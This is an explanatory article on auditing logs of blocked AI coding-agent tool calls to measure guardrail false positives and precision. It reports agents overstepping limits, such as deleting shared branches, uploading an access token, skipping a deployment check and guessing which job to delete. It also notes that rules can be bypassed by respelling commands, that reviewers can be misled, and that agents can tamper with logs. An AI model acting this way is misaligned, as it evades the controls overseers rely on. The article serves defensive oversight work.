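# Using logs of blocked agent actions to tune and check guardrail policies

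## How agent permission systems block actions

An AI agent is a language model that acts by operating other software. The model produces only text, so it acts by writing tool calls, which are requests in a fixed format that name a tool and give its arguments. The program around the model carries out these requests, which may run a command, change a file, send data or start another program. Coding agents, which write and test software on a developer's machine, make many tool calls in a session, and occasionally one does damage. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists cases from the company's incident log, including an agent that deleted shared branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction and one that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster.

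A permission system tries to stop such calls before they run. It uses a guardrail, a check outside the agent that allows or blocks each call. The records of blocked calls form a block log, which the people who maintain the guardrail can use to check whether its rules do what they intended. How much they can learn from the log depends on which calls reach the guardrail and what information it uses.

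The simplest check is to have a person approve or deny an action, but this works badly when there are many requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, used to ask users before running most commands, and that by August 2026 they were approving 97% of the prompts. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. The same article gives better evidence from an experiment in which 910 of 1,053 paid testers approved a plainly dangerous command that the experimenters had slipped into a prompt. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) summarises a survey by Michael and Roesner, who compared five commercial agents and found that users often had to choose between burdensome manual approval and automated decisions by a model.

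### One call from proposal to decision

Anthropic's account of auto mode, the setting in which a second model reviews Claude Code's actions, describes a case where a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches". (A branch is a parallel line of work on the same code. Some branches exist only on the user's machine, others on a server that colleagues share.) The agent lists the branches on the server, builds a pattern to select some of them, and writes a tool call with the command line as the tool and a delete command as the argument. The program around the model holds the call until the guardrail returns a decision. The guardrail blocks the call because the request was vague, the deletion is irreversible, and the user may have meant only the local branches. The program then returns the refusal to the agent in place of the command's output, and the agent continues from there.

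*Agentao* (2026), which describes a runtime for tool-using agents, writes the decision as a function:

D : T × A × Σ × P → {allow, prompt, deny}

T is the set of tools, A the possible arguments, Σ the state of the session and P the policy in force. The state matters a good deal in practice, because the same command to delete branches would be fine if the user had named those branches a minute earlier. With "prompt", a person decides whether the call is allowed or blocked.

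### Fixed rules, sandboxes and model-based reviewers

Guardrails compute this function in different ways. The oldest is to match actions against a list of patterns. In Claude Code, a user or administrator writes deny, ask and allow rules, and the program checks them in that order and stops at the first match. A narrow allow rule therefore can't override a broad deny rule. For example, if a deny rule covers every command that starts with `aws`, an allow rule for `aws s3 ls` has no effect. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code enforces these rules regardless of what the model has concluded about its instructions.

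The program, though, compares the text of the command. A rule against commands that begin with `git push` (which sends local work to the server) does not match `git -C . push`, which does the same thing. A rule meant to confine the download program `curl` to one website over one protocol fails to match when an option comes before the address or when the address is in a variable. Fixed rules are fast and give the same answer every time, but they cover only the spellings their writers thought of.

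A sandbox avoids the spelling problem by limiting what a running process can reach. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs commands inside limits that the operating system enforces, and OpenAI's *Sandbox* notes that any program started by such a command inherits them. By default, the agent on a developer's machine can write only inside the current workspace and has no network access, so both spellings of the push command fail because neither can reach the server. Unless someone has listed the permitted destinations, the limits block uploads to the company's own build server as well as to a stranger's. They also don't stop the agent from deleting a file inside the workspace by mistake.

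Neither kind of check has access to the user's request. A model-based reviewer is a second AI model that receives the proposed call with part of the conversation and judges whether the call should run. It can tell a user who asked for this exact deletion from one who asked for a tidy-up, but its decisions are less predictable. In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Willison (2026) objected on launch day that AI-based protections against planted instructions are non-deterministic by nature, and said he would rather have a sandbox that restricts files and network connections deterministically. OpenAI largely agrees about its own reviewer. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, its researchers Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report that red-teamers misled the reviewer into approving commands, and they do not expect systems of this class to offer deterministic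 guarantees.

In practice, companies use all three together. OpenAI (2026) describes running Codex internally with a mandatory sandbox, a network list that blocks one text-sharing site and allows OpenAI's own domains, fixed rules that allow read-only inspection commands, and a model-based reviewer for requests to leave the sandbox. If one layer allows or blocks a call, the call may never reach the next layer, so a reviewer's log covers only part of what the agent did.

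### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic launched auto mode in March 2026 and has since made it the default for interactive sessions. The launch design sorts calls into three tiers. In the first, tools that cannot change anything, such as file reads and text searches, run immediately, as do calls that match the user's allow rules. The second tier lets the agent write and edit files inside the project directory, on the reasoning that people can review those edits later through version control. The third tier sends everything else to the reviewer, including shell commands, web fetches, external tools, and file operations elsewhere on the machine.

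Anthropic's current documentation, *Permission modes*, keeps this order but adds exceptions. For example, writes to certain protected paths go to the reviewer even when an allow rule matches. Auto mode also suspends allow rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code, such as one that covers every `python` command, while a narrow rule like `npm test` stays in force. Even a narrow rule can let through a destructive argument that its author did not foresee. The reviewer never receives that call, so the reviewer's log has no entry for it. An optional setting sends nearly every shell command to the reviewer, which adds a delay each time.

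The reviewer in the launch design works in two stages. Stage one outputs a single token, block or allow, and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it returns "allow", the call runs. If it returns "block", stage two takes the same input with a different final instruction and reasons step by step before giving the final verdict. This split saves compute because most calls pass stage one and need no reasoning. Stage two removes most of stage one's false alarms but lets a few more dangerous calls through. On Anthropic's internal traffic, it reduced the share of harmless calls blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%.

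Anthropic restricts what the reviewer receives. At launch, it received the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's prose or any tool output. Leaving out the prose prevents the agent from arguing the reviewer into an approval. Leaving out tool output protects against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page or file that the agent will read. However, it also removes context that matters to anyone reading the log later. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the reviewer's input doesn't show whether the agent looked the job up or made the name up. Anthropic has since widened the input somewhat. The reviewer now also receives the project's standing instruction file and, before a command that could discard unsaved work, a report on whether such work exists, but it no longer receives read-only lookups. This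 describes the requests that Claude Code itself sends. In many sessions, Anthropic's server now does the review as part of the main model's requests.

Most of the reviewer's instructions are a fixed template. Organisations adapt it through slots, of which there were three at launch: a description of the trusted environment, a list of things to block, and a list of exceptions. The block list has since split in two, so Anthropic's configuration reference names four:

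| Slot | What it holds | What can override it |
|---|---|---|
| `environment` | Trusted repositories, domains, storage and services | Not a block rule; it tells the reviewer what counts as external |
| `hard_deny` | Boundaries that no request may cross, such as sending data to outsiders | Nothing inside the reviewer |
| `soft_deny` | Destructive or risky actions | An exception in `allow`, or an explicit request by the user |
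| `allow` | Exceptions to the soft blocks | A matching `hard_deny` rule |

The entries are ordinary prose, and Anthropic advises writing them as one would describe the infrastructure to a new engineer. An explicit request has to describe the action itself. For example, "force-push this branch" authorises a force-push, which overwrites history on the server, but "clean up the repo" does not. The slots are additive, so a developer's personal `allow` entry can cancel a soft block set by the organisation. A company that wants a firm boundary therefore has to use a hard block or a fixed deny rule.

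When the reviewer blocks a call, the agent receives the reason, which in most current sessions is the name of the matched rule, such as "Data Exfiltration". At launch, the agent was also told to find a safer path and not to work around the block. A mistaken block usually leads to just one retry, and the session continues. Because the agent can retry, a log can contain several entries for one thing it was trying to do. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and a person decides whether to allow the pending action. Approving it turns auto mode back on. Unattended runs have no one to make that decision, so at launch Claude Code ended them at the limit. According to the current documentation, the call doesn't run and the agent keeps working.

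### Codex Auto-review

Codex runs commands inside its sandbox without review. It asks for approval when it needs to do something outside those limits, such as reach a blocked website or edit a file outside the workspace. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes how Codex sends these requests to a second agent instead of stopping to ask the user. The sandbox limits stay the same.

This reviewer receives more information than Anthropic's. It sees the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls and their outputs, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can run read-only checks if context is missing, but rarely does. Under the default policy in OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, low-risk and medium-risk actions can proceed if the rules allow it. High-risk actions need sufficient authorisation from the user and must not match a deny rule, and critical-risk actions are always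 blocked. If the review hits an error or times out, the action doesn't run. Claude Code also refuses a call when its reviewer returns no usable verdict, so in both systems some refusals don't reflect a judgement about the action.

In a snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, which Trębacz and colleagues label illustrative, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to review. The reviewer approved 713 of those, or 99%, and denied 7. After 4 of the denials the agent continued by a safer route, and after the other 3 it stopped and asked the user. Seven cases would be little evidence on their own, but they also report that in the internal deployment generally, the agent finds an acceptable solution after more than half of denials.

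Neither figure shows whether the reviewer was right. An agent can find another path after either a correct or a mistaken block, and a 99% approval rate could result from a well-behaved agent or a lenient reviewer.

When the reviewer denies an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction not to pursue the same outcome through a workaround. Three denials in a row, or ten within the last fifty reviews, interrupt the current turn. A user who disagrees with a denial can approve that exact action for one retry. The reviewer considers the user's approval when reviewing the retry but can still deny it.

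### Written and intended policy

To call a block mistaken is to compare it with something, and the text of the rules won't serve, because the text may be what is wrong. Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyBank*, a paper on agents that learn from corrections to their rules, give a definition that carries over well. They treat a policy as a function that takes a situation and an action and returns "permit" or "deny". One such function comes from the rules as stated. Another represents what the organisation really requires. A policy gap exists when the two disagree on at least one action in at least one situation:

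Gap(W, I) = {(s, a) : W(s, a) ≠ I(s, a)}

Here W is the written policy, meaning the rules as the guardrail applies them. I is the intended policy, meaning what the people who wrote the rules wanted to allow and block, including cases they never wrote down. (Choi and colleagues call these "specified" and "required".) With a model-based reviewer, W depends on both the wording of the rules and how the model interprets it, so either can cause W and I to differ, and the same call may get different answers at different times.

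Their examples of these gaps come from customer service. An airline's rules offer compensation to customers who complain of a delay "and want to change or cancel", but the airline meant to compensate anyone who was delayed. A shop's rules allow exchanges only for a different version of a product, so a customer whose chair arrived broken can't exchange it for the same chair. Travel insurance covers cancellation for "health or weather reasons", which were meant as examples but which a literal reader takes as a complete list.

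Guardrails on coding agents have gaps of the same kind. Auto mode treats any unlisted destination as external, so it may block a push to another of the company's own repositories, which Anthropic counts among the most common false positives. The rules can also allow unsafe actions. At launch, they let the agent install any software package already declared in a project's files. Willison pointed out that this gives no protection when an attacker has compromised a declared package and the project doesn't fix its version. A package called LiteLLM had been compromised that same morning.

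### Outcomes and rates

Crossing the guardrail's decision with the intended policy gives four outcomes. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 tool calls, of which the intended policy would allow 980 and block 20, and the guardrail blocks 25:

| | Intended policy would allow | Intended policy would block |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrail blocks | False positive: 10 | Correct block: 15 |
| Guardrail allows | Correct approval: 970 | Missed action: 5 |

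The false-positive rate is the share of acceptable calls that the guardrail blocks, here 10 of 980, or about 1%. The miss rate is the share of unacceptable calls that it allows, here 5 of 20, or 25%. Precision is the share of blocked calls that were unacceptable, here 15 of 25, or 60%.

Of these rates, only precision can be calculated from the block log alone, once someone has judged its 25 entries. The other two need counts from the bottom row, which a log of blocked calls doesn't include. Precision also depends on the agent's behavior, so it can change even if the rules and how well the guardrail applies them stay the same. If the agent became better behaved and only 4 of its 1,000 calls were unacceptable, a guardrail with the same miss rate would catch 3 of them and still block about 10 acceptable calls, the same 1%. Precision would drop to 3 in 13, or 23%.

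Reviewers have to judge each block in a log against the intended policy to decide whether it was correct. To find what the guardrail missed, they have to look outside the block log, at the calls it allowed. They also have to check whether earlier judgements still hold when the policy changes. For example, when auto mode launched, its default rules blocked pushes straight to a repository's main branch because they bypass review by colleagues. The current defaults allow these pushes, so a block that was correct under the March rules would now be a false positive for any team that agrees with the change.

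## What a record of a blocked action contains

A reviewer usually judges a block later, using whatever someone chose to record. They have to work out what the call would have done, whether the user had authorised it, and why the guardrail refused it. The example record below is for the request to "clean up old branches". It is invented except for its rule, which is one of the defaults in Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* and allows an agent to delete branches on a server only if the user has named both the operation and its target.

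| Field | Example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Call and arguments | Shell: `git push origin --delete fix-login old-search maria/export` | What would the call have done? |
| User's request | "clean up old branches", the only message so far | Had the user authorised it? |
| Reviewer's input | The user's message and the proposed call, without the list of branches the agent had read | What could the reviewer have known? |
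| Rule and version | "Git Destructive" in `soft_deny`; defaults from one numbered release, company settings of 3 October | Which text applied that day? |
| Stated reason | "Deletes remote branches the user did not name" | Why did the reviewer refuse? |
| Models | Agent: model A, release 12. Reviewer: model B, release 4 | Would the same models decide this way again? |
| Session and time | Session 81c4, 5 October, 14:02 | Which other calls belong with this one? |
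| Agent's next step | Deleted two merged branches on the user's machine | What did the block cost, and did it hold? |
| Human override | No override; at 14:10 the user asked the agent to delete `fix-login` and `old-search` on the server | What did the user want? |

With all of this information, a reviewer can easily tell that the block was correct. The command would have deleted three shared branches from the server, which the user hadn't yet mentioned. When the user later named branches to delete there, Maria's wasn't among them.

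### Removing one field at a time

If a record omits the arguments, a reader can't tell whether the agent was trying to delete branches on the user's machine or on the server. Some Claude Code screens omit them. The notice after a denial leaves out the command, and the "Recently denied" tab shows only the agent's summary of what a shell command was for. A summary such as "Remove stale branches" could describe either deletion, and it was written by the agent whose call was blocked.

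If the user's request is missing from the record, a reader can't tell an unauthorised deletion from one the user asked for by name. The latest message alone may not be enough. For example, if a user says "don't push until I review" early in a session, auto mode's reviewer will block later pushes because of that instruction.

The record needs a separate field for the reviewer's input because that input can differ from the full conversation. When a conversation gets too long, Claude Code summarises the older part, and Anthropic warns that this can remove a message that set a boundary. Someone reading the complete transcript would then think the reviewer had failed to apply an instruction it never received.

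The record contains the rule that blocked the action and the rule's version, so reviewers can tell whether the rule was badly worded or badly applied. They can also tell whether the block came before or after a rule change. For example, version 2.1.211 of Claude Code widened the range of pushes that auto mode allows by default.

A stated reason helps to catch a correct block made on the wrong grounds. Suppose the reviewer had refused the deletion because it took the company's own server for an outsider's. The block would still be correct, but the list of trusted servers would need fixing, and the next ordinary push would probably fail too. (A model's explanation isn't always what produced its decision, so this field is a lead rather than proof.)

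Without the model versions, readers can't tell whether two similar calls got different answers because the rules changed or because the reviewer model changed. A change of reviewer model is easy to miss in Claude Code, which selects the model itself. Without the session, readers can't match later entries to this one, so the next two fields are lost too.

The agent's next step shows whether the block prevented the action. If the agent had then deleted the same branches through the hosting service's web interface, the block would have failed, and the second call would be a missed action. The override field is the most direct evidence of what the user wanted, but it doesn't establish what the organisation wanted, since a user can approve something that company policy forbids.

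Even the full record doesn't show whether the three branches had unmerged work. Someone would need to check the branch list that the agent read, or the repository as it stood at 14:02.

### Events that resemble a block

An agent's action can fail to happen for several reasons, and only some of them involve a guardrail. Claude Code can export a stream of events through OpenTelemetry, a common standard for sending logs to a company's own servers. Anthropic's *Monitoring usage* describes what each case produces:

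| What happened | What Claude Code exports |
|---|---|
| A guardrail blocked the call | A `tool_decision` event marked "reject", usually with source "config" or "hook", and no `tool_result` |
| The tool ran and failed | A `tool_decision` marked "accept", then a `tool_result` with success "false" |
| A person answered "No" at a prompt | A `tool_decision` marked "reject", source "user_reject" |
| A person dismissed the prompt | The same, with source "user_abort" |
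| The model refused | An `api_refusal` event if the API marks the response as a refusal; otherwise only the agent's reply |
| A rule had removed the tool from the agent's view | No event for the missing call |

In this table, a hook is a program that a user or administrator attaches to a point in the agent's work, such as the moment before a tool runs.

Counting tool errors, the agent's own refusals and human denials as blocks would distort any rate calculated from the log. A tool error is not evidence about the policy, and if the agent declines to act, the guardrail isn't tested. A human "No" is evidence of what one user wanted at that moment, which may have had little to do with safety. In Claude Code, users can attach a comment to a "No", which is passed to the agent as the reason, so they can use the prompt simply to steer the work. The comment is therefore worth keeping with the record.

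The source labels can be misleading. In non-interactive sessions, a call that matches a deny rule in the user's personal settings is labeled "user_reject", although no person rejected it. "Config" also covers cases where the permission prompt failed. A sandbox can stop a command after the permission system has accepted the call and the command has started, so the refusal would look like an ordinary tool error.

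Actions blocked without a verdict from the reviewer need their own label. If auto mode's reviewer returns something that Claude Code can't parse, the call doesn't run, but it also doesn't appear in the "Recently denied" tab. OpenAI likewise separates timeouts from denials in Codex, and the agent receives a message that a timeout alone doesn't show that the action is unsafe. A team that counted these cases as false positives would look for a fault in the rules when the problem was an unreliable service.

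### Rules that leave no record

In Claude Code, a deny rule for `Bash(rm *)` leaves the shell tool available and blocks matching commands when the agent tries them. A deny rule for `Bash` or `Bash(*)` removes the tool from the agent's view, and one for `mcp__*` hides every tool from an external server. The agent can't call a hidden tool, so rules that hide tools produce no blocks to log.

A count of zero blocks is therefore very weak evidence of how such a rule affects the agent. The rule may have prevented many harmful calls, many useful ones, or none. Any problems it causes show up elsewhere, for example when the agent does a task awkwardly with another tool or tells the user that it can't do it.

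One remedy is to record the rules in force at the start of each session. Claude Code's `managed_settings_resolved` event does this for settings an organisation manages centrally. With an extra option on, it includes the deny rules, showing the name of each recognised tool and hiding the rest of the rule. A team that wants to know how often agents would try to use a forbidden tool can deny it through a hook. The tool then stays visible and each attempt leaves a record, though agents waste some attempts.

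### Counting intentions instead of records

Precision calculated from raw log entries can be misleading because agents retry blocked actions. Suppose an agent tries to push work to an internal repository that is missing from the trusted list. It uses the plain command, then a full web address, then a small script, and the guardrail wrongly blocks all three. On the same day, the guardrail correctly blocks two unrelated deletions. Two of the five logged blocks were correct, so precision is 40%. If the three push attempts are counted as one action, two of three blocks were correct and precision is 67%. An agent that kept retrying after correct blocks would instead make precision look too high.

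Counting by intention means grouping the blocked actions in one session that were meant to have the same effect on the same target. Claude Code's `prompt.id` helps because it links every event to the user message that triggered it, but it isn't enough by itself. One message may lead to two unrelated blocks, and a message that only tells the agent to carry on gives the same attempt a new identifier. If a user message changes what the agent is authorised to do, as the one at 14:10 does in the example, the attempts before and after it should be counted separately because the correct decision may have changed.

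One blocked call can contain several actions. Claude Code blocks a compound command if any part of it matches a deny rule, so a single record may cover a forbidden deletion and four harmless commands on the same line. Someone has to split such records by hand or with a parser.

The record should keep the number of attempts after grouping. Three tries at one goal may be the first sign that the agent is looking for a workaround, or that it got no useful reason for the first refusal. But Claude Code pauses auto mode after three blocks in a row and Codex ends the turn, so a run of three doesn't show whether the agent would have stopped by itself.

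Anthropic advises sorting events by timestamp. Claude Code also numbers its events, but each run of the program has its own numbering, so the numbers start again when someone resumes a session later. Sorting by number alone could put the agent's next step before the block.

### What current products record

By default, Claude Code's telemetry would keep very little of the worked record. The `tool_decision` event would show that Claude Code rejected a shell call in a given session, with an identifier for the call and the source "config". The command appears only if an administrator turns on detailed tool logging, and the user's words appear only if another setting is on. "Config" covers project settings, personal rules, company policy and the permission mode, and the event doesn't show which one matched. The event also has no field for the reviewer's reason or model.

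Claude Code runs the `PermissionDenied` hook whenever auto mode refuses a call, and passes it the call's exact input. According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, the hook also runs when the reviewer reached no verdict, so it covers refusals that the "Recently denied" tab omits. The hook can signal that the agent may retry, except in those no-verdict cases.

The recorded reason for a block may give little detail, whatever a team collects. According to *Configure auto mode*, it is the fixed text "Blocked by classifier" in most sessions, because the reviewer scores severity instead of writing an explanation. Anthropic's other documentation describes a reason that names the matched rule. The difference may be due to versions, so a team should check what its own installation writes before relying on this field.

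Working out which rules were in force when an action was blocked also requires combining sources. The settings event can include a digest, a short code computed from the centrally managed settings. Machines with the same digest run the same managed policy, but the digest doesn't cover a developer's personal settings. Anthropic's *Automate actions with hooks* gives an example that logs the time and file of every settings change during a session, but not the new text. The simplest complete source is probably the command `claude auto-mode config`, which prints the rules the reviewer uses, including the built-in ones. A team could save that output whenever Claude Code or its settings change.

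Codex keeps up to ten recent denials per conversation thread and stores transcripts of review sessions on the user's machine. OpenAI suggests asking Codex to analyse them before changing a policy. *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry Observability* (Vaughan, 2026) describes an exported event that gives the decision and its source. A team can use it to list, for example, every shell command a user approved in the last day. Vaughan adds that an organisation can use these events to prove that no command ran without a matching approval rule or a human click. That proof would require every event to arrive, but the same article recommends keeping just 10% of telemetry for routine monitoring, which would lose the records of about nine in ten blocked actions unless the team exempted them from sampling.

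Other products differ mostly in how they identify the rule. Anthropic's documentation for Cowork, another of its agent products, describes a decision event with the same accept-or-reject field and list of sources as in Claude Code. The *Decision records* documentation for ai-tool-guard, a library for developers who build their own agents, describes a record with an identifier, the verdict, the tool, the reason, a risk level and the list of matched rules. With that list, someone can count blocks per rule without guessing which rule applied.

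### Secrets and personal data

The fields needed to judge a block are also the sensitive ones. A blocked upload may have an access token in its arguments, and a user's request may mention a customer by name. Anthropic warns that detailed tool logging can contain the same sensitive content as the session itself. Another option exports the full requests and responses exchanged with the model, and Anthropic notes that these include the entire conversation history. Events can also include the user's email address, so a block log can show what individual employees were doing.

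The log needs some detail, because reviewers can't judge a block from a bare rejection. A team can keep full details only for blocked calls and the steps around them, in a store that few people can open. Masking should leave the facts needed to judge the case. For an upload, "Sends [access token] to paste.example.com" is enough, but masking the address as well would make the upload impossible to judge. Replacing a value with a digest doesn't protect it if it's easy to guess, as a branch name or weak password can be. Anthropic makes its settings digest optional for this reason, since someone could recover a short policy by computing the digests of likely ones.

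A record that only points to a transcript loses its evidence when the transcript is deleted. Claude Code deletes session transcripts after 30 days by default, so a team that reviews its log every quarter needs to copy the relevant messages into the record, subject to any retention rules.

### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

An agent that can write to the log can delete the entry for a blocked call. It can also add false entries, which may be worse. A forged override, or a series of invented blocks on a harmless-looking destination, could persuade the people who maintain the rules to add an exception. An agent with no such plan of its own could still do this by following an attacker's instructions in a web page.

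An agent often runs with the user's access to files, which can let it alter logs on the user's machine. Codex keeps its transcripts in the user's home directory, and Anthropic's example of how to log settings changes also writes there. A sandbox that confines writing to the project directory would protect both, but only while it's on and nobody has approved an exception.

Sending events to a separate server as they occur is safer. Claude Code ignores a repository's attempt to choose where telemetry goes, and it doesn't pass the telemetry settings to the commands the agent runs, so those commands don't inherit the server's address or credentials. A repository can still switch event logging off unless the organisation's managed settings or the user's launch settings set that option. Administrators who depend on the log should set the destination and turn event logging on centrally.

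Vaughan recommends storing events in a service that prevents anyone from altering them once written, but this doesn't help with events that never arrive. Claude Code numbers its events, so a gap in the sequence from one running program suggests that some are missing. A program that never exported anything leaves no gap, so a team would also have to compare the log with another record of which sessions took place.

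Even a securely stored log can contain untrustworthy text, because the agent wrote the command and its description, and either could include text meant to influence a later reader. If a team has a model analyse the log, as OpenAI suggests for Codex, that model should treat the logged text as evidence and never as instructions.

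## Telling correct blocks from false positives

Adjudication means deciding after the fact whether a block or an approval was right. For a block, the labeler (a person or a model) determines whether the intended policy would have allowed the call, given the facts when the agent made it. The labeler needs more verdicts than "right" and "wrong", because a guardrail can be right by accident and a record can contain too little information to judge.

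| Verdict | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct block | The intended policy would block the call, for the reason given | The agent tries to delete shared branches that the user never named, and the reviewer cites the missing request |
| Correct block, wrong reason | The intended policy would block the call, but on other grounds | The agent skips a safety check during a deployment, and the reviewer objects to the deployment |
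| False positive | The intended policy would allow the call | The agent pushes to one of the company's own repositories, which nobody has listed as trusted |
| Undecidable | The record lacks a fact, or the policy's authors haven't settled the question | The agent deletes something, and the log omits what |

The deployment example adapts a case from Anthropic's incident log, in which a deployment failed a preliminary check and the agent retried with a flag that skips the check. Suppose the user had asked for the deployment, but the reviewer blocked the retry on the grounds that the user hadn't. The block would be correct because the retry skipped a check, but the stated reason would be wrong. A quick way to catch such cases is to ask whether the stated reason would also block an acceptable call, such as a deployment that had passed every check.

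Some products include labels of this kind. Future AGI's *Review guardrail activity* describes a log viewer in which a user marks each check that fired as Correct, False Positive, False Negative or Unsure. None of these labels identifies a correct block made on the wrong grounds, so the user would have to explain that in the comment field.

A team that drops undecidable blocks from its log will get a misleading precision rate. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for testing how agents handle risk, dropped eight samples that its human annotators couldn't settle. Four had no clear user request, and the other four had more than one defensible label. Dropping them is reasonable in a benchmark, but a log is different. Suppose that of 25 blocks, 13 were correct, 8 were false positives and 4 are undecidable. Precision is then between 52% and 68%. Dropping the four gives 62%, which assumes that they resemble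 the other 21. They probably don't, since they were undecidable because the requests were ambiguous.

### When the user's consent is unclear

Labeling is easy if the user asked for the exact action or ruled it out. It is hard when the user's request might cover the action but doesn't specify it. In another case from Anthropic's log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched the computing cluster, chose the job with the closest name and tried to delete it. Anthropic thinks this should be blocked, because the job might have belonged to someone else.

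The block would still be right if the agent had guessed correctly, provided the policy is meant to stop agents from guessing at what to delete. But if the search had returned only one job under the user's name, "my job" would almost certainly mean that job, and the block would be a false positive. The reviewer at launch couldn't have known this because it received no tool output, but the labeler is judging the block, not the reviewer's diligence. If the record omits the search results, the labeler can't tell whether the agent was guessing and should mark the case undecidable.

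The labeler should therefore use every fact in the session at the time, including facts the reviewer never received, and ignore what emerged later. Two identical calls can also need opposite verdicts if permission ends between them. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026), a study of whether guardrails respect authorisation, gives the example of a customer-service agent that may issue refunds while it has an active delegation but not after someone revokes it.

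Other cases depend on how the organisation wants agents to read a phrase. Anthropic describes a user who said "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of changes awaiting review) and an agent that then overwrote the branch's history on the server. Under Anthropic's policy the user didn't consent to that, because they never mentioned it. A team whose developers each work on their own branches might consider the overwrite an ordinary part of cleaning up. If that team's policy doesn't cover this, a labeler who picks a verdict is setting policy, so it would be better to send the case to whoever owns the rules.

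*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) traces the causes of false alarms in 22 benchmark runs. In 15 of them, the user had authorised the recipient in ordinary prose, which the automatic list of permitted recipients didn't use. Anyone who reads the conversation can see that these are false positives. The other 7 came from ambiguous policy. In one, a user asked the agent to share a named file with a colleague outside the company. The agent shared the file without opening it, although a rule told it to read content before sharing it externally. The paper counts this as a false alarm because the user had already chosen the file. A cautious company might disagree, since people forget what is in their files.

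The choice of labeling policy can noticeably change a measured rate. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of side effects that users hadn't authorized, found that the rate fell to 7.6% when only changes visible to outsiders were counted, though large differences between models remained. Comparisons made under one labeling policy are probably more reliable than the absolute number.

### Anthropic's false-positive rate

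Anthropic's March 2026 evaluation of auto mode used 10,000 real tool calls from its employees' sessions. The false-positive rate was 8.5% after stage one and 0.4% after stage two. If nearly all the calls were harmless, those rates correspond to about 850 mistaken blocks after stage one and about 40 after stage two.

Anthropic doesn't explain how it decided which calls were harmless. If people judged the blocked calls, the result depends on how they handled cases like "cancel my job". If Anthropic assumed that ordinary traffic is harmless, 0.4% is the share of all calls that the reviewer blocked. Some of those blocks may have been correct, which would make the true false-positive rate lower.

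Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, found a much higher false-positive rate on harder cases. They wrote 128 prompts for infrastructure tasks in which the user's goal is clear but the target, extent or risk isn't, and compared auto mode's decisions with their own reference answers. The false-positive rate was 31.9% on the 160 actions that reached the reviewer. This is compatible with Anthropic's 0.4%, because the prompts were chosen to be ambiguous and most daily requests are probably more routine. But a team can't assume it will get Anthropic's rate, especially if its users tend to give vague instructions.

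Few other figures are available for comparison. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists nine properties that a good benchmark should measure and singles out the rate of false denials on legitimate tasks, which it describes as "almost always omitted from the studies".

### Why a low error rate can still fill the log with mistakes

A false-positive rate of 0.4% sounds as though nearly every block must be correct, but precision also depends on how common harmful calls are. If h is the share of calls that are harmful, m the miss rate and f the false-positive rate, then

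precision = h(1 − m) / [h(1 − m) + (1 − h)f]

Suppose 10 of 10,000 calls are harmful. The reviewer wrongly blocks 0.4% of the other 9,990, or about 40. It also blocks about 8 of the 10 harmful calls, assuming the 17% miss rate that Anthropic measured on a separate set of harmful actions. About 8 of its 48 blocks are therefore correct, a precision of about 17%.

| Harmful calls per 10,000 | Correct blocks | False positives | Precision |
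|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 40 | 2% |
| 10 | 8.3 | 40 | 17% |
| 48 | 40 | 40 | 50% |
| 100 | 83 | 40 | 68% |

The numbers of harmful calls in the table are assumptions. The calculation also assumes that both error rates, which come from different collections of calls, hold for the same traffic. Still, when harmful calls are much rarer than 1 in 200, most log entries will be false positives, even though the reviewer almost never blocks a harmless call.

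A precision of 17% may be acceptable. If each mistaken block causes one retry, stopping 8 harmful actions in this example adds about 40 retries. Using stage one alone would be much worse, because even if it caught all 10 harmful calls, it would also block about 849 harmless ones, for a precision of just over 1%.

### Denials at Gusto

The same arithmetic helps in judging a claim about how auto mode performs at a customer. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, an article on Anthropic's product site, describes its use at Gusto, which sells software to small businesses. A team there found that roughly 10% of its session transcripts since mid-May 2026 included a denial. Vorwerck calls this evidence that the reviewer is "doing real work without dragging on legitimate tasks". Written out in full, the argument is something like this:

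1. About 10% of sessions contain at least one denial.
2. Denials mostly stop actions that the reviewer ought to stop.
3. Denials in 10% of sessions are too few to slow legitimate work.
4. So the reviewer does real work without slowing legitimate work.

Gusto's team counted the denials, and there is no particular reason to doubt the count. But Vorwerck's conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that the denials are mostly correct, which a count can't show.

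To see why, suppose that no agent at Gusto ever attempted anything harmful. With a false-positive rate of 0.4%, the chance that a session of n calls includes at least one denial is

1 − (1 − 0.004)ⁿ

For n = 26 this is 9.9%. Sessions of 26 calls would therefore produce Gusto's figure from false positives alone.

This calculation assumes that Anthropic's rate applies at Gusto, that every session has the same number of calls, and that each call has the same independent chance of a mistaken block. The last assumption is certainly too simple, because one unlisted repository can cause several mistaken blocks in a session. The same number of mistakes would then affect fewer sessions, and sessions would have to average more than 26 calls to reach 10%. Variation in session length also raises the average needed. A higher false-positive rate lowers it, to about ten calls at a rate of 1%. Vorwerck doesn't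 report how many calls Gusto's sessions contain, so the denials could be mostly correct or mostly mistaken.

The claim that work isn't slowed also needs other evidence, such as how much time agents lose after a denial. Vorwerck quotes one Gusto engineer, Chad Kunsman, who said that when auto mode stopped him, the agent had drifted from his request and the block "made sense". Kunsman knew what he had asked for, so he could judge whether the block was correct. But this is one person's recollection of a rare event, in an article the vendor published.

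### What unlabeled blocks leave open

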